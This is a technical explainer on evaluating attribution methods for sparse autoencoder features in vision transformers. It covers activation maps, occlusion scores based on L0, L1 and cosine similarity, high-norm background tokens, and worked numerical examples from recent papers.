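# Evaluating attribution methods for sparse autoencoder features in vision models

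## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean for an image region to drive it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a much longer vector, called the code, in which few entries are non-zero. Researchers hope that each entry will respond to one thing a person could name, such as a dog's nose or a yellow flower. A feature is an entry together with its learned direction. The technique spread through work on language models, and researchers have also applied it to vision models since about 2024.

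An attribution method tries to identify what in an image activated a given feature. It assigns a score to each region of the image, and researchers usually draw these scores as a heatmap. A heatmap can look sensible and still be wrong, so it needs testing. To test it, researchers must first decide which number the heatmap explains and what counts as a region contributing to that number.

### Patches, tokens and self-attention

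Most of this work concerns vision transformers, an architecture introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned position embedding, since nothing else would indicate where the patch came from. The model also adds an extra vector, the class token, to the start of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image. Each layer then updates all 197 vectors, or tokens, and the classifier uses the final state of the class token as its summary of the image.

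Inside a layer, one component processes each token separately and another, self-attention, mixes them. For every token $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$, so token $i$ receives a weighted average of values from the whole image. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and the model adds their combined output to what token $i$ held before.

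After a single layer, the token for one patch can carry information from the opposite corner of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information and found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. Other heads stayed local in those layers, and the distance grew with depth. By the later layers, a token's place in the grid shows where its vector started but is a poor guide to what the vector now contains.

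### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Take one token $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, from a chosen layer. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

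and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ is the code, and its entry $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$. Row $k$ of the encoder matrix acts as a detector for the feature, and column $k$ of the decoder matrix, written $w_k$ below, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes the sum of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

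In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) worked on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They expanded each token of 768 numbers into a code of 49,152.

Three variants recur in the literature:

- A ReLU SAE is the one above; its penalty produces sparsity but also shrinks every positive activation towards zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.
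- A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, has nested dictionaries: the first block of features must reconstruct the token without help, then the first two blocks together, and so on, which pushes general features to the front.

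*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the name Matryoshka for a different design, which nests several values of $k$ over one dictionary.

The number of active features per patch varies widely between sparse autoencoders. *CFM* (2026), a method built on CLIP patch tokens, allows an average of 12 out of 8,192. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, found roughly 500 or more per patch in their CLIP SAEs with 49,152 features. One image region can therefore drive hundreds of features at once, and an attribution map for one feature doesn't show what drives the others.

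The variant also affects what a change in activation means. Under TopK, a feature keeps its value only while it ranks among the $k$ largest, so hiding part of the image may set it to zero because another feature now ranks above it, even though the evidence for the original feature is intact. The BatchTopK rule that Bussmann and colleagues use keeps the largest entries across a whole batch during training, then avoids this problem by switching to a fixed threshold.

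### The number to explain

An attribution method explains a single number, the target activation. An SAE on patch tokens gives each feature one activation per patch, which is 196 per image for a 14 × 14 grid, so someone has to choose which number to explain.

Published papers differ in how they handle a feature's activations across tokens. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, treat the activation at one token as the target and show maps for the token where the feature peaks. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image-generating transformers, also uses the maximum and keeps at most one patch per feature and image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) averages each feature over all tokens, on the grounds that many tokens encode much the same thing. Lim and colleagues describe picking reference images by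 the mean activation over patches, but their formula for image-level activation in the same paper counts the patches whose activation is above a small threshold.

The way we combine a feature's patch activations into one score per image can reverse a ranking. Suppose each image has 196 patches, and a feature has an activation of 8 on one patch of image A, 1 on 40 patches of image B, and 0 on all other patches. Image A ranks higher by maximum activation (8 versus 1), but image B ranks higher by mean activation (0.20 versus 0.04) and by number of active patches (40 versus 1). A gallery of "the images that most activate this feature" would therefore show different images depending on the measure.

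The class token raises a separate difficulty because it has no position. As Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, there is no "top-activated patch" to display for a class-token feature, so any map of it has to come from tracing the activation back to the image. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trains and scores its SAEs on the class token alone, where reconstruction is easier: the SAE recovers 99.3% of the variance, against 94.7% for one trained on patch tokens. Zaigrajew and colleagues face the same mapping problem because they train on CLIP's pooled output and get one code per image.

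An attribution method tested on patch features may not carry over to class-token features. Joseph and colleagues found that the share of features that ever activate rises with layer depth in class-token SAEs and falls in patch-token SAEs. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the class token's summary of the whole image.

### Firing, necessity and sufficiency

Write $a(x)$ for the target activation on image $x$, and let $R$ be a region that a heatmap paints red. A reader can take the red to mean any of the following:

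- **Firing:** the feature's activation is high at the tokens inside $R$.
- **Necessity:** removing $R$ and leaving the rest makes $a$ fall.
- **Sufficiency:** keeping $R$ and removing the rest still gives an activation close to $a(x)$.

An activation map shows where a feature fires without any change to the image. Because self-attention mixes information between tokens, that location may not be the region that caused the feature to fire. Testing whether a region is necessary or sufficient requires an intervention, and the two tests need different interventions.

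Both also require a fill, such as grey, blur, the dataset mean or generated content, because a transformer that expects a full image needs something in place of the missing pixels. The target activation then depends on the fill as well as on which pixels are missing. If an image of only fill gives an activation of 3, a region that gives 4 with the rest of the image filled has raised the activation by only 1.

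A hypothetical case with two regions, A and B, shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The feature's activation is 10 on the full image and 0 when the whole image is replaced with fill. In one version the feature needs both regions, and in the other either region is enough.

| | Requires both | Either will do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B visible | 10 | 10 |
| Only A visible | 0 | 10 |
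| Only B visible | 0 | 10 |
| Neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing A, B present | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of removing B, A present | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on an image, and two regions can contribute to it. If the feature requires both regions, removing either one lowers the activation to 0, and restoring either one alone leaves it at 0. A removal map therefore shows two strong regions, while a map that scores each region by what it restores alone is blank. If either region is enough, removing just one changes nothing, but restoring either one alone brings the activation back to 10. Someone who only removed regions one at a time would then wrongly conclude that the feature depends on nothing in the image.

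Adding up the scores does not help, because the drops in activation from removing each region sum to 20 in one column and 0 in the other, while the activation was 10 in both. The two tests agree only when the regions' contributions add, for example when A contributes 6 and B contributes 4 whatever else is visible. Whether they add depends on the feature and the image, so it has to be checked case by case.

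A feature may need two regions together, or either one may be enough. The first pattern can come from the bias and ReLU. If each region adds 10 to the feature's input and the bias subtracts 10, ReLU outputs 10 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The second can come from the choice of target, the value being explained, with no change to the model. Suppose a picture shows two yellow flowers, each making the feature fire at 10 on its own patch, and assume for simplicity that neither affects the other's token. If the target is the feature's maximum activation across tokens, either flower is enough, and removing one leaves the target unchanged. If the target is the mean, each flower contributes half, and removing one halves it. If the target is the activation at the left flower's token, the left flower is necessary and sufficient, and the right one is irrelevant.

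Han and colleagues report what looks like a real feature that requires two things together. They write that their "Despair" feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. But they present it as a qualitative example and don't give its activations for the pills alone or the face alone, which would settle whether it requires both.

The same confusion occurs in language models. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" had received a high score, although the word "stop" is necessary in those phrases but not sufficient to make the feature fire. A score that mostly rewards recall does not reflect that difference.

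An image region drives a feature if its presence or absence changes the target activation under a specified intervention. Specifying the intervention means stating what is removed, what is kept, what fills the gap, and which activation is measured afterwards. Without these details, "the region that drives the feature" has no meaning, and scores based on removal, such as the change in a code's L0, L1 or cosine similarity, can't be interpreted.

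### A feature's activation is not the model's prediction

Older heatmap methods mostly explain a class score, such as the model's score for "goldfish". Explaining an SAE feature is a different task. If the SAE reads layer 11, the feature's activation depends only on the image, layers 1 to 11 and the SAE's encoder, so replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers should not change the feature's attribution map.

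The link from feature to prediction needs its own experiment. Stevens and colleagues encode a token, record the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$, change one entry of the code, decode, add the error back and compare the model's outputs before and after. Adding the error back means that only the chosen feature moves. Multiplying feature $k$ by $\gamma$ turns the token into

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k ,$$

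and with $\gamma = 1$ the model runs exactly as before. This experiment shows what the feature does downstream. It gives no information about which pixels set the feature off.

An image region can strongly affect a feature that has little effect on the model's prediction. If hiding the region lowers the feature's activation from 10 to 0, and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the class score, the class score falls by only 0.1 through that feature. This seems to be common. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares activations with contributions to the output in a standard vision transformer and finds that the contributions are sparser, which suggests that many units activate but contribute little to the output.

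Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also give different results for predictions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* selects a set of SAE features meant to account for a class score, then tests sufficiency by keeping only that set and necessity by removing only that set. On a supervised vision transformer, the best selection scored 94.1% on the sufficiency test and 99.6% on the necessity test, while randomly chosen features scored 30.2% and 78.1%. Because random features also score fairly high on the necessity test, the sufficiency test separates good selections from bad ones far better in this setting.

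Even correctly identifying the region that drives a feature doesn't show what in the region matters, because texture, colour and shape share the same pixels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the images that most activate a feature, with the active regions marked, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. On bird photographs, with features from the vision encoder DINOv3, the language model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images on which the feature is inactive raised this to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions of the image with the feature turned up and down raised it to 74.8%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the language model, and the test was deliberately hard, since Gu and colleagues chose pairs that the encoder represents as similar. Still, the language model had the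 feature's location from the start, and most of the improvement came from adding images on which the feature is inactive.

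## Does the place where a feature fires show what made it fire?

An activation map, the usual picture of a vision SAE feature, marks the patches whose tokens have a high activation for that feature. The marked pixels are often the cause, as readers tend to assume. But a token in the later layers of a vision transformer can hold information from anywhere in the image, so the cause may also lie outside the marked patches.

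### Building an activation map

Lim and colleagues' SAE, PatchSAE, encodes all 197 tokens that CLIP produces for an image at the output of layer 11 (of 12). They run it over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keep the images with the highest image-level activation as each feature's reference images. To map where a feature fires within an image, they multiply the pixels of each patch by the activation at that patch. Strongly active patches stay bright and patches at zero turn black. One map leaves yellow flowers visible, and another leaves dogs with black, white and brown coats.

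Stevens and colleagues start from part of an image rather than from a feature. A user marks some patches, such as the wing of a blue jay. The software encodes the tokens at those patches, adds up their codes, picks the features with the largest totals and retrieves the images on which those features are strongest. Highlighting shows how strongly each patch of a retrieved image activates the feature. For the blue jay's wing, the retrieved images suggest a "blue feathers" feature.

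Lim and colleagues make the stronger claim for their maps. They call the maps "spatial attribution" and write that the mask highlights "the contributing patches". Their main example is two hen pictures in different styles. One feature fires on the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" each fire in only one.

In one sense "contributing" is exactly right. If the target activation is the mean over the $N$ patch tokens,

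$$a(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_k(h_i),$$

then token $i$ contributes $z_k(h_i)/N$ and the contributions add up to the whole. The activation map is a perfect breakdown of the score over tokens. The error comes in when someone reads "token $i$" as "the pixels of patch $i$". Lim and colleagues don't test that step: their experiments switch features on and off and measure classification accuracy, without hiding any part of an image. The black mask also makes the error harder to notice, because it hides the places where the real evidence might be. Their online demo does let users turn the mask off.

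Stevens and colleagues use their retrieved images to form hypotheses, which they then test. When they suppress the "blue feathers" feature, a bird classifier changes its prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. As the previous section explained, such tests measure a feature's downstream effects. In an experiment closer to the question of place, they suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch of an image and passed the result to a classifier that labels each patch separately. The labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels barely changed. In this example, the feature's location mattered for the labels predicted there, but the experiment doesn't show which pixels made the feature fire there.

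### How attention separates a feature from its evidence

A simplified layer with one attention head and no normalisation is enough to show the problem. Write $u_k$ for row $k$ of the SAE's encoder and $h_i$ for what token $i$ held before attention. After attention, the input to feature $k$ at token $i$ is

$$u_k\cdot(h_i - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc},k} \;+\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_k\cdot v_j),$$

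and ReLU turns this into the activation. The terms before the sum depend on what the token already held. The sum depends on what attention brought in from the rest of the image.

Suppose an image shows pills spilled on a floor. Let the terms before the sum equal −2 at every token, and let $u_k\cdot v_j$ be 10 for the patch with the pills and 0 for all others. A floor token with an attention weight of 0.6 on the pill patch gets an input of −2 + 6 = 4, so the feature fires there. The pill patch's own token has a weight of only 0.1 on itself, so its input is −2 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The activation map therefore marks the floor and not the pills, even though the feature would not fire anywhere without the pills. Painting the floor patch grey might change little, since its token would remain and could still attend to the pills.

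The same equation shows why many activation maps correctly locate what made a feature fire. Each layer adds to a token's content rather than replacing it, so a patch token can keep much of the content of its own patch. Where that content dominates the feature's input, the feature fires at the patch that caused it to fire.

The class token has no patch, so a feature that fires only there has a blank activation map on every image, even the images that activate it most. Kim and colleagues describe one such feature, which they label "Green Image". A list of its top images shows which pictures activate it, but only their attribution map links it to image content, in this case green areas across the whole scene.

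Collecting more activation maps does not necessarily show what made a feature fire. If pills always appear on bare floors in the dataset, a feature for floors and a feature for pills that fires at floor tokens can produce identical maps. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result for language models. Observed activations do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, because two response functions can agree on every activation in the data and still differ under the intervention. Their theorem concerns a feature's effect on the model's output, so it supports the point about image regions only by analogy.

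### High-norm tokens in the background

Some background tokens are especially likely to mislead. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a family of vision encoders trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens were on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in uniform background.

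Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time to find out what the tokens contained. The numbers are accuracies in per cent.

| Token given to the classifier | Its position in the image | ImageNet class | Aircraft type | Car model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 41.7 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| High-norm patch token | 22.8 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Class token | not applicable | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

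A single high-norm token, usually from a plain patch of background, is far more useful for identifying the car in an image than an ordinary patch token, but it carries less information about its own position and pixels. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. An SAE feature for a type of car could then fire at one of these tokens, and its activation map would mark empty road instead of the car.

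A feature might also respond to the high-norm tokens themselves, regardless of what the image shows. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these outlier tokens to fewer than ten neurons that are consistently active at outlier patches. The strongest of these neurons activate at every outlier location. They are raw neurons, not SAE features, but an SAE trained on the same tokens could plausibly learn a feature for the same pattern. The patches where that feature fired most strongly would be scattered bits of background with nothing visible in common.

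The risk depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DINOv2 only at the three largest sizes, from ViT-L upward. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, they found them at both the base and large sizes. The high-norm tokens disappeared when they trained models with registers, which are extra tokens that, like the class token, belong to no patch. These results suggest that the DINOv2 maps from Stevens and colleagues, whose model was base-size, should be safe from this problem.

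Researchers also define these tokens in different ways. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% by norm, a rule that finds "outliers" in any model, even one whose norms don't form two separate groups. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule, the top 2.37%, to the small version of DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers at that size, so the two teams may have studied different kinds of token under the same name.

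Varma and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background structure, which fits poorly with the car result above. They trained an SAE on the tokens, took the nine patches that most activated each feature and had a vision-language model caption them. But a model given a patch of background will describe background, whatever else the token contains. Labelling features this way therefore assumes that the place where a feature fires shows what it responds to, which is in doubt. As a check that relies less on the patches, Varma and colleagues also projected the activations into CLIP's representation space, and they report strong agreement with the captions. This gives their reading some support, though it would be more convincing from a model that has the outliers Darcet and colleagues described.

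### Counting features that fire away from their evidence

Han and colleagues tried to count non-localised features, which fire at patches away from the image evidence they depend on. They trained one SAE for each of the 24 layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They flagged a feature when its most active patches did not match its attribution map, which they computed by passing relevance scores back from the feature to the image. Few features were flagged before layer 9, and all of those were class-token features. The share of flagged features then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22.

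Han and colleagues' leading example is the "Despair" feature. In one image, its strongest activation is at a token on the background floor, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills. Kim and colleagues show the four images that most activate this feature, number 6824. The activation spreads over distant regions, and the strongest token can fall on an incidental spot. Han and colleagues say that the feature needs both the pills and a frowning face, but they describe the attribution map as picking out the pills. If both are necessary, a correct map of the regions that drive the feature should mark the face too.

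The most active patches for the "Three" feature, number 14 at layer 22, look arbitrary. Kim and colleagues report that the attribution maps mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in another. "Three" is a reasonable name for that set. A single patch can be a poor summary of such a feature because no one patch contains the number of objects in a group. Still, this interpretation rests on a handful of images, and their account of the feature doesn't include the obvious control, a set of images with two or four objects.

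The 14% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on manual annotation, which Han and colleagues call "inherently subjective." They give no threshold for how far apart the two maps must be, so another person could flag a different set. They leave an automated criterion to future work.

The sample is also a problem, because Han and colleagues do not say that the first 100 features are a random sample of the dictionary. Even if they were, 14 out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22% (a 95% interval), and choosing the layer with the highest count out of many tends to select one where chance raised the count. The order of the features may also matter, because these are Matryoshka SAEs. The design by Bussmann and colleagues puts general features first, so if the SAEs follow it, the first 100 could contain an unusual number of broad, abstract features such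 as "Three". The order has no such meaning in the design by Zaigrajew and colleagues, and Han and colleagues do not specify which design they used. "Despair" is feature 6824, so it is not among the first 100.

The most serious limitation is that the count compares one map with another, so a mismatch can mean either that the feature really does fire away from its evidence or that the attribution map is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 features are truly non-localised and the attribution maps reveal 6 of them. If the maps are also wrong for 8 of the other 90, the reviewer flags 14 features, 8 of them by mistake. The published count doesn't rule this out. Han and colleagues ran insertion tests in which their attribution maps did better than activation maps on average, but that average doesn't show that the maps were right for the flagged features. In the later paper, Kim and colleagues say they do not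 claim formal causal identification.

High-norm tokens could explain some of the flagged features. Han and colleagues used a large OpenCLIP encoder, the kind of model in which Darcet and colleagues found such tokens, and the "Despair" feature peaks on background floor. Han and colleagues don't report token norms. Recording the norm at each feature's peak token would be easy, and it would separate features that fire at high-norm tokens from features displaced in some other way. This matters for choosing a remedy, since training with registers might fix only the first kind.

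### What activation maps are still good for

Activation maps take very little compute, because one pass through the model and one multiplication by the SAE's encoder produce the maps for every feature. An attribution map of the kind Han and colleagues use needs a backward pass for each target activation. In PatchSAE, about 149 features are active on an average token, so explaining all of them at a single token would take about 149 backward passes.

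Activation maps also show exactly where a feature fires, because they need no fill and no rule for spreading credit backwards. Someone who wants to edit a feature at particular patches, as in the sand experiment, needs to know where it fires.

Most features in the hand count looked localised, even at layer 22, where about 86 of the 100 passed. Han and colleagues show two features from that layer, "Human Face" and "Frown Face", that fire where their names suggest. The count has all the weaknesses described above, but it comes from researchers who were arguing against activation maps, and the maps still looked right most of the time.

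The maps look least reliable in the deep layers, where features tend to be richest in meaning. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of their 12-layer model and compared the top features on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11 the features represented the bridge, at layers 5 and 8 a triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were harder to interpret. PatchSAE and the SAEs from Stevens and colleagues both take their input from layer 11 of 12. That is the same relative depth as layer 22 of 24, where the count of non-localised features peaked. The models differ in size and training, so the 14% may not apply to the 12-layer models.

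A quick check for a single feature is to cover the patches that the activation map marks, run the model again, and read the activation at the same token. If it falls to zero, the marked patches were necessary, given the fill used to cover them. If it barely changes, either the evidence lies elsewhere or another part of the image is enough to activate the feature.

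## What do L0, L1 and cosine similarity say about a region?

The check just described tests one region by covering the marked patches and running the model again. Occlusion repeats this test for every region of the image to build a map. Researchers replace one region with fill, run the model and the SAE, record the result, and restore the region before moving on to the next. On a 14 × 14 grid with one patch per region, this takes 197 runs, including one for the intact image. Each run gives the activations of all features at all tokens, so the same runs can be used to explain every feature in the dictionary.

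Each run produces codes with thousands of entries, but a map shows one number per region. For a single feature, that number can be the fall in its activation. For the whole code, it has to summarize the difference between two vectors. L0, L1 and cosine similarity are obvious candidates because they are common in SAE work, but the region that matters most can differ completely depending on which one is used.

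### What the measures usually do

For a code $z$ and any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\lVert z\rVert_0 = \sum_k \mathbf{1}(z_k \neq 0), \qquad \lVert z\rVert_1 = \sum_k |z_k|, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2}.$$

L0 counts the active features, and L1 adds up their activations. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses both to describe how sparse a trained SAE's codes are. L0 makes a poor training penalty because it stays the same when an activation shrinks slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. The training loss in the first section therefore uses L1, and Stevens and colleagues keep L0 for choosing between trained SAEs in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

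L0 also varies across an image. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found 300 to 700 active features at each patch token of a CLIP model, with higher counts near the centre of the image. SAEs on the language model GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50 active features per token.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. SAE researchers use it to compare a reconstruction $\hat h$ with the original token $h$. A reconstruction with the right direction but half the correct length still gets a perfect score of 1, so cosine similarity can't replace the squared error.

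### Turning them into region scores

Let $z$ be the code of one stated token on the full image, and $z^{R}$ the code of the same token after fill has replaced region $R$. The three measures then give three region scores:

- The L0 score is the number of features that switch on or off between $z$ and $z^{R}$.
- The L1 score is the summed absolute change, $\sum_k |z_k - z_k^{R}|$.
- The cosine score is $1 - \cos(z, z^{R})$.

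These scores are constructions from standard parts, not an established attribution method. The closest published uses compare codes without removing any region:

- *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the active features of a vision transformer on original, noisy and adversarial images (images altered to make the model err). Its measures include counts of active features and Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either.
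- *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) computes the cosine between the codes of the same patch in an original image and a corrupted copy.
- *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) computes the cosine between pairs of patches in one image, to test whether patches from the same region have more similar codes than equally distant patches from different regions.

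The fine-tuning study found nearly identical distributions of cosine similarity in a standard model and one fine-tuned on blurred images. Based on this, it suggests that the fine-tuned model's extra robustness may not come from fundamentally different representations. That may be right, but cosine similarity doesn't detect changes in the overall scale of activations. If blurring halved every activation in the standard model and didn't change the fine-tuned model's activations, all the cosine similarities would still equal 1 in both models.

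Each region score also depends on which token's code is used to compute it. Covering a patch changes that patch's own token, so a score that sums the changes over all patch tokens partly measures how much each patch differs from the fill. Since CLIP's central patches have more active features, a map of L0 scores summed this way would probably be brightest in the middle of many images.

### A worked example

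Suppose a token's code has five features and the image has three regions, A, B and C. The table shows the code before and after removing each region, with the three scores.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | L0 score | L1 score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | | | |
| A removed | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 4.85 | 0 |
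| B removed | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| C removed | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.105 |

Each score ranks a different region first. Removing A halves every active feature, which gives A the highest L1 score. But no feature switches on or off and the code keeps its direction, so A scores zero on the other two scores. Removing B affects only weak features, but three of them switch on or off, so B has the highest L0 score. Removing C eliminates the second-strongest feature, which changes the code's direction the most, so C ranks first on the cosine score.

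The cosine score is small for B because activations enter it as squares. If a removal sets some features to zero and leaves the rest alone, and those features made up a share $s$ of the code's squared length, the score is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - s}.$$

Feature 2 accounts for 9 of the 45.25 units of squared length, which gives a cosine score of 0.105. Features 3 and 4 together account for only 0.25 units, which gives about 0.003. In a realistic code with 500 equally active features, a region that completely switches off one of them gets a score of 0.001.

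Feature 1 depends only on region A, since removing B or C leaves it at 6. Anyone who used the L0 or cosine score to explain feature 1 would conclude that A has no effect on it. The L1 score does rank A first. But a score for the whole code gives the same ranking for every feature, so L1 also ranks A first for feature 2, which depends more on C, and for feature 3, which depends more on B.

The phrase "change in L0" is ambiguous too. It could mean any of three counts:

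| Count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that switch on or off | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Fall in the number of active features | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Features whose activation changes at all | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Region B's count falls from three to one in the second row because feature 5 switches on and offsets one of the features that switch off. Region A comes first in the third row, but that row's count would be almost useless in a real model, where nearly any edit to the image changes every active feature at least slightly. L1 has a similar ambiguity. For region B, the summed absolute change is 0.9, but the sum of the activations falls by only 0.5.

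### Scoring one feature

Attribution concerns one feature at a time, and the natural score for feature $k$ is the signed drop in its activation,

$$\Delta_k(R) = z_k - z_k^{R}.$$

| Drop in activation | A removed | B removed | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

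For a single feature, the L1 score is the absolute value of this drop, so it doesn't show whether the activation fell or rose. Feature 5 is off in the full image and turns on when B is removed, so its drop is −0.2. The absolute value, 0.2, would look like support from B. Something in B may have suppressed the feature, or the fill itself may activate it, as a grey square might activate a feature for plain surfaces.

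The L0 score for one feature is 1 if the feature switches on or off and 0 otherwise. A drop in activation from 6 to 3 scores 0, and so does a drop from 6 to 0.01.

Cosine similarity is not useful here because it doesn't measure how far the activation fell. The cosine between two positive numbers is always 1, for example $(6 \times 3)/(6 \times 3)$, and it is undefined if either number is zero.

Even the signed drop tests only for necessity, so it can be zero for each of two regions when either one is enough.

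### Region size and fill

Sharma (2026) measured the signed drop for real SAE features on aircraft photographs in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The model is a ConvNeXt, which combines information from neighbouring positions with learned filters rather than self-attention. Its last stage produces a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, and an SAE encodes each vector into 8,192 features.

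Sharma picked eight features by hand, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and fuselage windows, and took the 50 test patches that most activated each. Sharma blurred either the patch itself or the 3 × 3 block around it and, as a control, blurred an area of the same size at a random place in the same image. The table gives the average fall in the feature's activation at its original position.

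| Area blurred | Around the feature's peak | Random place |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.310 | 0.033 |
| 3 × 3 block | 1.578 | 0.286 |

Blurring the feature's peak lowers its activation far more than blurring a random location, at both blur sizes. The random control is essential because blurring any part of the image lowers the activation somewhat, and blurring a larger area lowers it more. The control for the larger block may be too strict. As Sharma describes it, the random block only has to be centred on a different patch, so it can still overlap the feature's peak.

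Region size also changes how the features rank by drop. The feature for the windows of business jets has the smallest drop of the eight for a single patch, 0.132 against 0.070 for a random patch. For the 3 × 3 block, its drop is the third largest, 1.625 against 0.372. Someone who tested only single patches might have concluded that the windows hardly mattered to this feature.

Sharma interprets the larger drops to mean that the evidence for a feature often extends beyond one patch. That seems plausible, since a row of windows can span several grid cells. But blurring a larger block also removes more image detail of every kind, and the average drop grew about fivefold while the blurred area grew up to ninefold. The drop per unit of area would therefore be larger for the single patch than for the block. A map built from large regions picks up more of the evidence that is spread out or duplicated,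 while one built from small regions locates evidence more precisely, so a drop is hard to interpret without knowing the region size.

The drops are also hard to judge because the paper gives the features' original activations only after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A reader can't tell whether a drop of 1.578 is most of a feature's activation or a small part of it. Reporting each drop as a share of the original activation would solve this. The eight features were easy to interpret and the images were those that activated them most, so the results may not hold for a typical feature on a typical image.

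In the same experiment, blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered the score for the correct aircraft type by 4.503 on average, while setting the feature to zero at all 49 positions lowered it by only 0.098. The region evidently affects the prediction mostly through other features.

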